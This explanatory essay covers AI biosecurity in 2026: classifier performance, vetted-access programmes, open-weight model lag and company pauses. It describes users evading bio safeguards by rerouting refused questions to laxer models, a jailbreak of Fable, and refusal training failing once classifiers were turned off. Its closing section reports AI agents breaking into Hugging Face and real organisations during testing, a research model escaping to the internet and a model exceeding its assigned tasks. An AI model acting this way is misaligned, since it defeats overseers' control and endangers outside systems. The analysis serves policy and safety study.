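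Anthropic gives one refusal rate from real use, in a hacking case. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, and the safeguards were less consistent when the purpose was harder to see. That is far short of the standard OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke described, which is fewer than one failure in 100,000. Biology has its own classifiers, so the rate there may be much better, but outsiders have no figure to check.

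### What Claude blocked and what it answered

After Anthropic banned the accounts in the first case, the operator of the service returned within days and was using new identities within weeks. It also changed the service so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models, and Claude wrote much of the code for this. The virus project continued even though the classifier had blocked the request it was built to block, and Claude helped edit the project's research documents. One company's strict filter protects the public much less if customers can take the same question to a laxer competitor.

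The second case concerned an animal virus that could cause a pandemic if it became able to spread between people. A researcher studying how it adapts to new hosts exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, getting help with planning, data analysis and writing. The researcher did all of this with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models and have looser safeguards. Anthropic believes that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these ones, and that the help was mostly clerical.

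This is decent evidence that the strong filters worked, though Anthropic is estimating how much its own model helped. It also shows one way fast development could undo the protection. When Anthropic retired Sonnet 4, the researcher moved to Haiku 4.5. As a company retires old models, the weakest one it still sells gets stronger, so safeguards that were adequate for the weakest model in 2025 may not be adequate for the weakest in 2028.

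The third case involved Opus 5, a much stronger model that anyone can buy and that Anthropic treats as bioweapon-capable. A customer of another reseller used it to write a complete grant application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics. The proposal was about genes that help a family of viruses escape the immune system. Its stated aim was to weaken a virus by removing such a gene, so the classifiers did not block it. Anthropic points out that the same knowledge would be just as useful to someone who wanted to preserve or strengthen a virus's ability to escape the immune system.

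The last two cases involved venoms and toxins, which can be used to develop painkillers or poisons and do not spread from person to person. The classifiers hardly interfered. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these users were skilled researchers working on new compounds.

Anthropic concluded from these three cases that, because a classifier cannot reliably tell what a skilled user intends, it "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm", and that "the only safe way" to offer frontier biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. The company therefore agrees with its critics that general access to advanced biology is unsafe, but disagrees with them about whether it can remove those capabilities from a model and sell the rest to everybody. Its policy with Fable is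 roughly to do this. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that general customers cannot use Anthropic's most capable model for protein design and some other research biology. But Opus 5 had no such limit on the work in the third case. If an expert-level grant application counts as a frontier capability, Anthropic was breaking its own rule in the summer of 2026.

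None of the five biology cases involved Fable or Mythos. That is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic had less than three months of Fable use to examine. The model first went on sale in June 2026, and Anthropic withdrew it for part of that time.

The same report also describes a group in northern Yemen that was certainly building weapons and used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all, and the group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success. Anthropic has since introduced classifiers aimed at this sort of work. The case shows that organised weapon-makers will use an ordinary commercial model if they can, and that they can get a lot of help from it in a field where the company has not yet built strong filters. It is weaker evidence about biology, because Claude writes software well, whereas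 somebody with a good plan for a biological weapon still has to do all the laboratory work.

### Bans without proof of intent

Anthropic describes the people in the five biology cases as working scientists and says it is not claiming they intended harm. It withheld their names and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

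Reading more of their messages might not have settled the question. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet bioweapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. A scientist in such a programme could describe the work to Claude honestly, and an investigator who read every word would still not learn its purpose. Secretive behaviour can also have an innocent explanation. In the fifth case, the researcher told Claude to keep descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports for a national programme, which might have been an attempt to hide a weapon or just ordinary confidentiality.

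Anthropic didn't have to judge the users' research to ban them, because they were in places where it does not offer Claude and had disguised this. It says it banned the venom and toxin researchers for breaking its regional rules. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* adds that the company erred on the side of caution in every case because of what was at stake.

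Location is much easier to establish than intent, and a company is entitled to enforce its terms. But the location rule would not apply to a customer in Boston who asked the same questions from a university address. The five cases do not show whether Anthropic would have noticed or banned that customer.

### Ordinary research or a warning

Some scientists thought Anthropic had made routine work sound sinister. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told *Science* that many of the experiments, if not all, were essentially basic research, according to Dnews' *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;*. Researchers often study mutations that have already appeared in nature to learn how a virus causes disease, which does not mean they are designing a worse one.

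Andersen also worried that companies like Anthropic can judge whether research is dangerous "and then they can just shut it down" (quoted in Wain-Hobson, *Anthropic Park 2*). Anthropic is not a scientific regulator, and it publishes no procedure for a banned virologist to appeal to other virologists. It has also said too little about the five projects for anyone else to check its judgement.

Simon Wain-Hobson, who has long campaigned against risky virus research, objects that none of the critics mentioned that the users had all hidden who they were and tried to get past the safeguards, which he thinks conscientious researchers would not do. His complaint about the coverage is fair, but the concealment is weaker evidence than he suggests. A virologist in a country that Anthropic does not serve can use Claude only by hiding where the request comes from, whether the project is a vaccine or a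 weapon. Deliberately sending refused questions elsewhere, as Anthropic describes in the first case, is more suspicious, although a vaccine researcher tired of refusals might want to do that too.

Gregory Koblentz, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, said it was impossible to tell from the report whether the research had any connection to a state weapons programme. He would want to look at the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and at other evidence that the country had such a programme. An AI company mostly cannot collect this information, though intelligence agencies can collect much of it.

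Marc Eloit, a virologist who retired from the Institut Pasteur in Paris, saw no case in the report where scientists would have needed AI. But he thought that AI puts such methods within reach of more people, and that the risk that it will find entirely new ways to make a virus more harmful was "very real".

Specialists in security and public health were generally more alarmed. One of them told *Science* that there would not be five more warnings before something bad happened. In *Anthropic report*, physician Céline Gounder (2026) said she was "very, very worried" and pointed out that Anthropic had blocked the work voluntarily and that no legal guardrails protect against such use. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants somebody to review the most powerful models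 for national security risks and tell the public that this is happening. Representative Greg Casar complained in Common Dreams that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction".

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the five projects were, and there is too little public evidence to tell who is right. They are closer on who should decide, since Andersen dislikes a private company having the power to stop research and Casar dislikes the public depending on a company to use that power. An outside body with access to the evidence could address both objections if scientists and governments trusted it.

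Anthropic says the five cases are evidence of serious dual-use research by people with links to "state actors of concern" who routinely evade its controls. It says they are not evidence of an imminent threat, and it does not claim to have caught a weapons programme. The cases are a warning about states and their laboratories, and none of them involves an amateur using a chatbot, which is the main worry in the argument against open sale.

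### Research that the filters block

Most people who run into a biology filter have done nothing wrong. *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, an essay by an anonymous biologist, reports that when Fable 5 came out in June 2026, its filters blocked questions about personal health problems and undergraduate coursework. The biologist also thought it plausible that a user's past interest in biology could lead the model to refuse everything, though this is speculation. The essay is a polemic, but Anthropic evidently agreed that the filters were too broad.

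In August it retrained the classifier on rewritten rules to better separate everyday questions from dual-use research. According to Forkast, blocks of harmless questions then fell by 85%, which would reduce the 1,000 false alarms in the invented example to 150.

The figure doesn't cover dangerous questions. A company can reduce false alarms by training a filter to better distinguish harmless questions from dangerous ones, which doesn't reduce safety, or by making it more lenient, which lets more misuse through. Anthropic says it did the first. To confirm that, an outsider would need to know how many dangerous questions the filter missed before and after the change.

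The retraining did little for working biologists. Fable still handed over questions about virology, toxicology, molecular design and drug design, and Forkast judged it not yet usable for professional research. AI might do the most good in these subjects. Axios reports that in the same month, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing a drug. The company acknowledged that this ability was promising and dangerous.

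The amount of research lost to filters is hard to measure. A scientist who gets a refusal can complain or switch to a competitor, but there is no record of an experiment that nobody thought of because the model would not discuss the subject. Estimates of lost research therefore depend on anecdotes from annoyed users, which may exaggerate the harm from any single refusal and still miss most of the total loss.

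### The misuse that nobody sees

Anthropic published only the most notable and novel of the cases it had found, and it could not include any that it had missed. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. The search covered only one company's users, and only those it already had a reason to examine. The true amount of worrying use is at least what Anthropic found and could be far greater.

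The cases are also unrepresentative, because Anthropic found people whose accounts looked odd. Investigators know what signs resellers and disguised locations leave, but a lone customer who used a real name and a valid credit card and asked a few careful questions would leave very few. The five cases include no amateurs, which might mean that amateurs are rare, that the filters discourage them, or that Anthropic cannot see them.

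Large enforcement figures do not help much either. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, but that total covers every kind of violation, so it does not show how many bans concerned biology.

Other companies have disclosed less. Wain-Hobson cites a BBC article in which Google said somebody had tried to get complete instructions for making biological weapons from its Gemini model. This is evidence that at least one member of the public has asked, but filters should catch such open requests most easily, and Anthropic regards that openness as a sign that the person is not very sophisticated.

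All of this evidence comes from companies assessing themselves. WDBO notes that Anthropic published its report while planning to sell shares to the public. The report also came two days after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation. A company in that position would like to appear vigilant, and it may not mind if its models appear formidable. Yet Anthropic also admitted that Claude had answered most of the questions in three of the five cases and that a banned operator had returned within days. A company would not invent these admissions to impress investors. Independent checks are scarcer and less favorable. SFist's *Scientists Say AI Bots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford University, tested one company's model and considered the safeguards the company added afterwards insufficient.

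Nobody is known to have carried out a biological attack with a chatbot's help, although an enormous number of people use chatbots. Defenders of open sale can cite this record, but good safeguards are only one possible explanation for it. If 100 customers want to make a weapon and the safeguards stop 99 of them, one person gets help. The same is true if only one customer wants to make a weapon and the safeguards stop nobody. If that person has a 0.1% chance of succeeding within a year, the year will almost certainly pass without an attack in either case.

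The difference matters for policy because switching off the filters would be a disaster in the first situation, but in the second it would only spare biologists some annoyance. A count of attacks cannot distinguish the two situations, but a count of serious attempts could, because the company would have a record of many blocked requests in the first and hardly any in the second. Companies could estimate that number from records they already hold. If they published it every year with their filters' error rates, and an outside auditor checked both, the public would have a much better idea of how much difference the safeguards make.

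## What happened when access was restricted, and how fast open models followed

A company that doubts its safeguards can sell to fewer people. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried this in 2026. Anthropic withheld a new model from the public for about two months, while OpenAI gave approved customers a version with weaker safeguards of a model that anyone could already buy. Neither company controls how soon someone else publishes the weights of an equally capable model.

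### Two months of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to a fixed group of critical infrastructure companies. It restricted access because of hacking risks, not biological ones, as Mythos could find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. The companies used it to find and repair flaws in their own systems under a programme called Project Glasswing. Vesti.bg, a Bulgarian news site summarising a TIME article, reported that some people gained unauthorised access to Mythos that same month.

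On 9 June Anthropic put a version of Mythos on general sale as Claude Fable 5. When a customer asked about hacking, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the customer saw a notice of the change. Fable also switched models, at first without notice, when its filters flagged possible distillation, which means training a smaller model on a stronger model's answers. AI researchers objected, and two days later Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible. Anthropic had a reason to care about distillation because it is one way open-weight developers catch up.

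On 12 June, three days after the launch, Amazon warned senior White House officials about a jailbreak in Fable. The White House responded by putting Fable and Mythos under export controls that applied to all foreign nationals. The Stimson Center reports that complying with the rule was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone. Fable was back on sale by August, when Anthropic loosened its biology filters.

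The order was poorly targeted. Nationality is a weak predictor of whether someone wants to commit mass murder, and an American with bad intentions would have kept access if Anthropic had found a way to comply. Vetted customers lost Mythos too, although the jailbreak was in Fable. Stimson points out that the administration had recently clashed with Anthropic over military use of Claude, so outsiders had reason to wonder whether safety was the only motive.

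The withdrawal showed that a company can take back a model if it has kept the weights private. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, neither the company nor the White House could have done anything about the jailbreak on 12 June.

The episode also shows that a company may keep a restriction only briefly. Anthropic withheld Mythos in April because of its capabilities. By June it was selling a version to the public, relying on new safeguards and without waiting for a competitor to publish an equivalent model.

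### One set of weights, two products

OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, its first restricted model for biology, on 16 April. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes the next version, from June, as GPT-5.5, the company's main model at the time, with further training. The programme was a limited preview until September. Since then, eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for access, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

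OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6 on 30 October, the same day as its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026). The model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, which had by then been on the market for almost two months. At Astra's launch, OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that everyone with a ChatGPT Plus, Pro, Business or Enterprise subscription would get the model within days. OpenAI therefore sold the same model to the public first and later let approved organisations use it with fewer refusals.

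On a test of risky biological knowledge that OpenAI developed with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and got 63.3% right, while Rosalind-6 refused 9.4% and got 78.3% right, according to Infobae.

Rosalind-6 looks much more knowledgeable, but the difference comes from the refusals. Dividing the correct answers by the share of questions that each model was willing to answer gives

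Astra: 63.3 ÷ 70.8 ≈ 89%

Rosalind-6: 78.3 ÷ 90.6 ≈ 86%.

This comparison is rough, because the two models answered different questions and OpenAI scored the most common answer from 32 attempts at each question. But it suggests that the public product performs as well as the restricted one whenever it answers.

The previous version, Rosalind-5.5, refused only 1.8% of the questions, so approved scientists now meet more refusals than they did in the summer. But the new model performs much better, with a success rate of 61.3% on tasks contributed by working scientists, up from 44.0%, and a medicinal chemistry score of 49.6%, up from 28.9%. These are OpenAI's own results, obtained with the most computing per question that it tried.

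Astra and Rosalind differ only in their safeguards and vetting, so an attacker who can get past Astra's safeguards does not need to apply for Rosalind. Even careful vetting of Rosalind's customers does not protect anyone if the public filters fail. Vetting reduces risk by letting OpenAI keep those filters strict without losing every biologist as a customer.

A test of a newer model shows how much those safeguards matter. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it also rates High in biology and chemistry (quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). SecureBio, a non-profit, tested the same underlying model with different combinations of safeguards (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). In one exercise, the model refused every request to help get a dangerous order past a DNA supplier's checks when all the public safeguards were on. With the classifiers off, an early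 version refused only 2.1% of requests, although earlier models had refused all of them in the same condition.

SecureBio, an outside tester, found this serious weakness 18 days before release and reported it to OpenAI, which supplied a new version that refused every request even without classifiers. But refusal training that worked in one version had almost stopped working in the next, which is the sort of mistake critics expect when companies release models a few weeks apart. SecureBio adds that a company may turn classifiers off for trusted customers. The model's own refusals are then the main protection left inside the product, so a failure that would hardly affect the public could matter a great deal for vetted access.

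### Who gets in

Organisations outside government that want Rosalind-6 must show that they have a legitimate use and control over log-ins, and must pass company verification and compliance checks. Approved customers must have a qualified person review the model's output before relying on it for an experiment, a publication or a major decision.

These conditions mean that OpenAI checks organisations and leaves them to monitor their own staff. A pharmaceutical company with a security department can probably do that well, but a small institute may depend on one busy laboratory manager. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) identifies insiders as a distinct risk because they bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring. Insiders also have a laboratory, materials and a respectable reason to ask. Vetting does not detect a scientist who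 passes honestly and decides to cause harm two years later, and it does little to stop a government that controls the institute applying for access.

The first organisations given access were ones a security official would choose. In May OpenAI began to sponsor access for developers of defensive tools and opened GPT-Rosalind to selected US government and allied partners. *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access* (Buntz, 2026) names Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which uses the model to help design medical countermeasures, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A third partner, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, used it to work on faster vaccines during a central African outbreak of a disease that had no licensed vaccine. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* argues that frontier AI "should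 meaningfully advantage those defenders".

That is a good argument for giving these laboratories access, but it doesn't justify excluding a university in Nairobi or São Paulo. Diseases often emerge in places whose scientists would find it hardest to pass an American company's compliance checks. Steph Batalis of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, told TIME that it is harder to define a legitimate researcher outside American institutions. OpenAI has since opened applications worldwide, but its plan for academic laboratories covers only universities in the United States.

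Price can also exclude people, but companies can address this fairly easily. In November OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra further trained for authorised security research, to a small group of vetted customers. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. A similar subsidy in biology could pay for vetting, which costs more per user at an institute with five scientists than at one with 5,000.

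People who do not apply, or do not pass, can use only the public model. To measure how this affects them, SecureBio uses 542 questions that experts with doctorates wrote and sorted by risk. Some cover the few subjects that SecureBio thinks companies should restrict most tightly, and others cover dual-use research that it would open to verified scientists. The rest are harmless or borderline questions that it thinks anyone should be able to ask. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports repeated runs of this test on models already on sale.

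Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, answered only 37.3% of the harmless and borderline questions on 29 October. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the riskier ones. Anthropic had apparently made its filters more accurate, not just more lenient. Outside evidence of this kind was missing when the company loosened Fable's filters in August. Even so, members of the public got no answer to over 40% of the questions that SecureBio considers suitable for everyone.

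Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, answered nearly all the harmless questions but refused only about 80% of the riskier ones, down from 88.5% in early October. The public gets only part of the benefit of Anthropic's strictness because an attacker can go to a laxer company, but Anthropic's customers still have all those questions refused.

James Diggans, who is responsible for policy and biosecurity at the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, told TIME that these refusals are frustrating for researchers but probably the right decision. Batalis points out that there is plenty of data on people who carry out cyberattacks, but no comparable record for biological attacks. With so few examples, a company that vets customers in biology has to guess what a bad applicant looks like.

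### Who decides

Anthropic and OpenAI imposed the April restrictions voluntarily and were free to drop them. Connor Leahy, US director of the campaign group ControlAI, compared this to letting companies decide how much toxic pollution to put into a child's drinking water. He said governments make that decision, whether well or badly. Mark DeSaulnier, a Democratic congressman from California, also sees a role for the federal government.

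On 2 June the administration ordered a clearinghouse to coordinate federal screening of selected frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. Ten days later it imposed the export controls. Leahy's principle is sound, but the export controls show that a government can respond to a leaking filter with a rule based on a nearly irrelevant criterion. Stimson argues that foreign countries learned they could lose American models overnight, and that some may turn to Chinese ones. Many Chinese models have open weights, so badly designed controls could increase the use of models that nobody can restrict.

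A government could avoid some of this by setting the standards for vetting and letting others decide individual applications. It could also let rejected applicants appeal, which would help foreign universities more than terrorists. Neither measure would solve the problem of models that people can get without applying.

### How far behind the open models are

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. The UK government's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, but only for hacking tasks. In April, TIME used an Epoch figure of three to seven months. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) cites an older one of six months to a year, and Stimson uses an estimate of six to nine months.

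These figures measure general ability or hacking, and the lag in biology could be shorter or longer. Models learn biology partly as a by-product of general training, so open models may pick it up along with other abilities. But developers who compete mainly on coding may put less effort into biology, and a few may deliberately leave some of it out.

A 2025 comparison suggests that open-weight models lag closed ones only briefly on written questions. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested what could happen if somebody tampered with it. On questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, a leading closed OpenAI model, according to Zhang. Two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss in August, so the lag on this test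 was less than four months. DeepSeek's model came out in late May, six weeks after o3, and nearly matched its score.

A single test is weak evidence. The best models all scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so the test may be too easy to show which is best. It also doesn't measure whether people would do better in a laboratory with one model than with another.

Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. If open models trail it in biology by 4 to 12 months, people could first download an equally capable model between September 2025 and May 2026. After that, no company's filters or vetting could keep that level of help from someone with suitable computers.

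No known attack has used such a model, but this is weak evidence because such attacks are rare. If the lag stays the same, an open equivalent of Fable 5 or Astra would arrive no later than 2027.

### What developers can do before they publish weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot tighten the safeguards later, so it has to get them right before release. Testing cannot fully make up for this. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". In the same month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out Claude Opus 4.6 helping "moderately-resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could still sell Opus 4.6 and keep monitoring it. The same doubt about an open-weight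 model is a stronger reason not to release it, because the developer could not act on better evidence afterward.

OpenAI went further than ordinary testing with gpt-oss by considering tampering. A developer that tests an open model only with its safeguards intact learns little about the version an attacker would run. Zhang reports that OpenAI concluded the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available. OpenAI released the model anyway, at a time when comparable models were already free to download. Developers use the term "marginal risk" for the danger a model adds beyond what people can already get. Measuring this is reasonable, but if every developer compares its model only with the others, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total risk keeps rising.

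Zhang wants developers to state before testing which kind of attacker they are testing against. His scheme describes an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A lone amateur with a laptop may be unable to restore anything a developer has removed from a model, while a group with one machine-learning engineer and a few months may manage it easily. A report that a model "resists tampering" therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of attacker the developer tested against.

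Removing dangerous biology from the training data is attractive for open models because it stays in effect after the download, unlike a filter on a company's computers. The best test so far concerns Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of ordinary text. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data that had been left out, and it gained a modest ability in a prediction task relevant to misuse. Chan and colleagues conclude that filtering the data is not enough on its own.

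Leaving out the data made the model less useful for harm, and even after the extra training it was apparently not very good. An amateur would also struggle to do that training. But this protection ends if one skilled person does the training and publishes the altered weights, because any amateur can then download them and the developer cannot recall that version either.

It is unclear how far Evo 2's result applies to chatbots. A chatbot learns biology from textbooks, papers and discussions, where dangerous and useful knowledge are mixed much more than in a list of genomes. That probably makes the dangerous knowledge harder to remove cleanly. It may also make it harder to restore, since an attacker would have to find and prepare a lot of suitable text instead of a set of sequences. The Evo 2 experiment is good evidence against treating removal as permanent, but it does not show that removal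 from a chatbot would be useless.

Specialised biological models are already much more open than the leading chatbots. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open source. The survey found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely available it was. Many of these tools need an expert user, which limits the danger from amateurs, but a chatbot that can run them for the user would weaken that protection.

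Zhang notes that official bodies in Britain and the United States have recognised restricting open-weight releases as one of the strongest safeguards available, but that no clear mechanism exists for doing so. A single country would also have limited power to restrict them, since several of the leading open models are Chinese.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that open models will catch up, and asks what people should do in the meantime. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can build defences against it.

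Her argument depends on a distinction between the frontier and a fixed level of ability. Training the world's best model gets more expensive every year, so governments can keep track of the few companies that can afford it, but matching any given level of ability gets cheaper. Building a bioweapon takes a fixed level of ability, so once a model can give a beginner enough help, an attacker doesn't need a stronger one.

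Toner illustrates this with imaginary nuclear weapons that need less uranium every year. At first, inspectors would only have to watch mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large garden, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to restrict a fixed level of AI ability forever would similarly require more and more surveillance and work less and less well. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) also argues that controlling which systems people build and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

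The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a company releases a model with a dangerous capability, and open models match it 4 months later. If people start building a defence on the day of the first release and it takes 12 months, it arrives

12 − 4 = 8 months

after anyone can download the capability. The result is the same if the company sold the original model to a billion people, to ten vetted laboratories or to nobody, as long as the open developers take 4 months. More generally,

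months without a defence = months to build it − lag of open models − months of advance warning.

| Case | Calculation | Months without a defence |
|---|---|---|
| Basic case | 12 − 4 − 0 | 8 |
| Open models take a year to catch up | 12 − 12 − 0 | 0 |
| Forecasters see the capability coming 6 months early | 12 − 4 − 6 | 2 |
| Limits on copying add 2 months to the lag | 12 − 6 − 0 | 6 |
| The defence takes 3 years | 36 − 4 − 0 | 32 |

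A month of advance warning helps as much as a month of extra lag, without requiring any restrictions. Toner therefore supports better forecasting and trials of how much models help people, along with modest delays to open releases. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, and that governments should be working on defences. By the basic case's figures, that buffer ended in 2025.

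A strict release policy can lengthen the lag between closed and open models if open developers depend on the restricted model. TIME reports that some of them have trained on data from leading closed systems, so they might progress more slowly without it. This is the best reason for Anthropic's limits on distillation, and it means the worked case slightly understates the effect of restriction. But open developers also make progress through their own research, and if they can't copy the newest model, they can often copy a slightly older one.

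Another objection is that the spread of older capabilities may not matter, because defenders will always have a stronger model to protect against attackers. Toner thinks this can work to some extent in some cases. It works best in cybersecurity. OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber helped to develop exploits for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux operating system, and that the company sent the software's maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed repairs. Few outsiders have checked these numbers, but a few months' head start can clearly produce a lot of repairs. In biology, a better model might design a vaccine sooner, but people would still have to test and manufacture it.

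Toner argues that using the buffer well is a better bet than trying to prevent the spread permanently, but she does not claim that her plan is safe. She writes that she doesn't like humanity's chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years. Somebody might also find a technique that makes models already in circulation much more capable, which would end a buffer without warning.

### What restriction buys, and for how long

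The worked case makes vetted access seem pointless because it leaves out the months before open models catch up. A rough calculation can include them, though **its numbers are invented**. Suppose an unguarded model creates one unit of danger a month until the defence is ready, public safeguards stop 90% of it, and vetted users add a negligible amount. Open models again catch up after 4 months, and the defence takes 12.

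| Policy for the first model | First 4 months | Next 8 months | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| General access, safeguards work as expected | 0.4 | 8 | 8.4 |
| General access, safeguards fail completely | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Vetted access only | 0 | 8 | 8 |

If the safeguards work, vetted access reduces the total danger by only about 5%, because nearly all the danger comes from models that anyone can download. If somebody finds a way past the safeguards that works for everyone, vetted access reduces the total by a third. Its main benefit is therefore to protect against a bad failure of the filters during the months when no free alternative exists.

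Defenders of general access can also cite this table. Once an equally capable open model is available, an attacker has little reason to struggle with Anthropic's filters, so banning sales of Fable at that point would hurt honest users a lot and barely hinder attackers. This is a fair objection to restricting old models, but it only weakly supports selling the newest one, because no downloadable model yet has its extra abilities.

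The balance also changes if each new model is more dangerous than the last. Companies could then restrict each one until open models caught up a few months later, which would keep the public permanently a few months behind. If the danger doubled every year, a permanent delay of 4 months would make the most dangerous widely available model about 21% less dangerous at any given time. That reduction is worthwhile but small compared with the effect of working safeguards or of a defence that arrives on time.

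All of this assumes that open models lag in biology by about as much as they do elsewhere. If the true lag were a year, vetted access in the example would prevent all the danger from this one model until the defence was ready. Measuring the lag would take fairly little extra work, since SecureBio and others already run the same biology questions on successive models. Companies could use a regular comparison of the best open and closed models, with the open ones tested after tampering, to estimate how many months of protection a restriction is likely to provide. Without that comparison, a company cannot know whether selling only to vetted customers protects the public for a year or for six weeks.

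## Whether companies have slowed down when safety required it

Restricting sales does not slow the development of the next model. People who argue against fast development assume that companies will keep building even when their safety work has fallen behind. Anthropic once promised not to do this, and in the second half of 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work over safety concerns. These few cases are the first real test of that assumption.

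### The promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if it could not put the necessary safeguards in place fast enough, and said that ordinary competition did not justify continuing. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company no longer commits to pausing when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

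The company's reason was that stopping alone would not help if rivals continued. This is true for biological misuse once a laxer rival sells an equally capable model, because attackers can use that model instead. But while Anthropic's model is the most capable on the market, stopping would deny attackers help they could not get elsewhere. The new policy roughly follows this distinction, but Anthropic decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

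Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, thinks the company dropped a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests. She called the change "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business". Her criticism is partly about motive, which is hard to establish. A simpler objection is that the new policy no longer applies when rivals are close, which is when a company is most tempted to continue and a promise to pause matters most.

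In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI had already said that it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them, and the clause lets the least careful company influence everyone else's standards.

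### What stopped in 2026

The two companies took at least six measures between August and December.

| Measure | Reason | How long | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning | Its agents broke into Hugging Face | Two weeks; longer for its largest run | Resumed in August |
| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses riskier training environments | Its models broke into real organisations during tests | Several weeks for the environments | Some cyber testing under way |
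| OpenAI stops training and internal use of its most capable models | A research model reached the internet | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The model went beyond its assigned tasks | No end date | GPT-6.2 Astra on sale since 17 November |
| Anthropic delays its next pretraining run | Precaution, according to the company | At least six weeks | Start planned for January |
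| Anthropic holds back some newer models | Filters against misuse need improvement | No end date | Still in force |

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped the closed environment where the company was testing it. According to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra* (2026), the pause covered only training aimed at products, though the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days after that run started.

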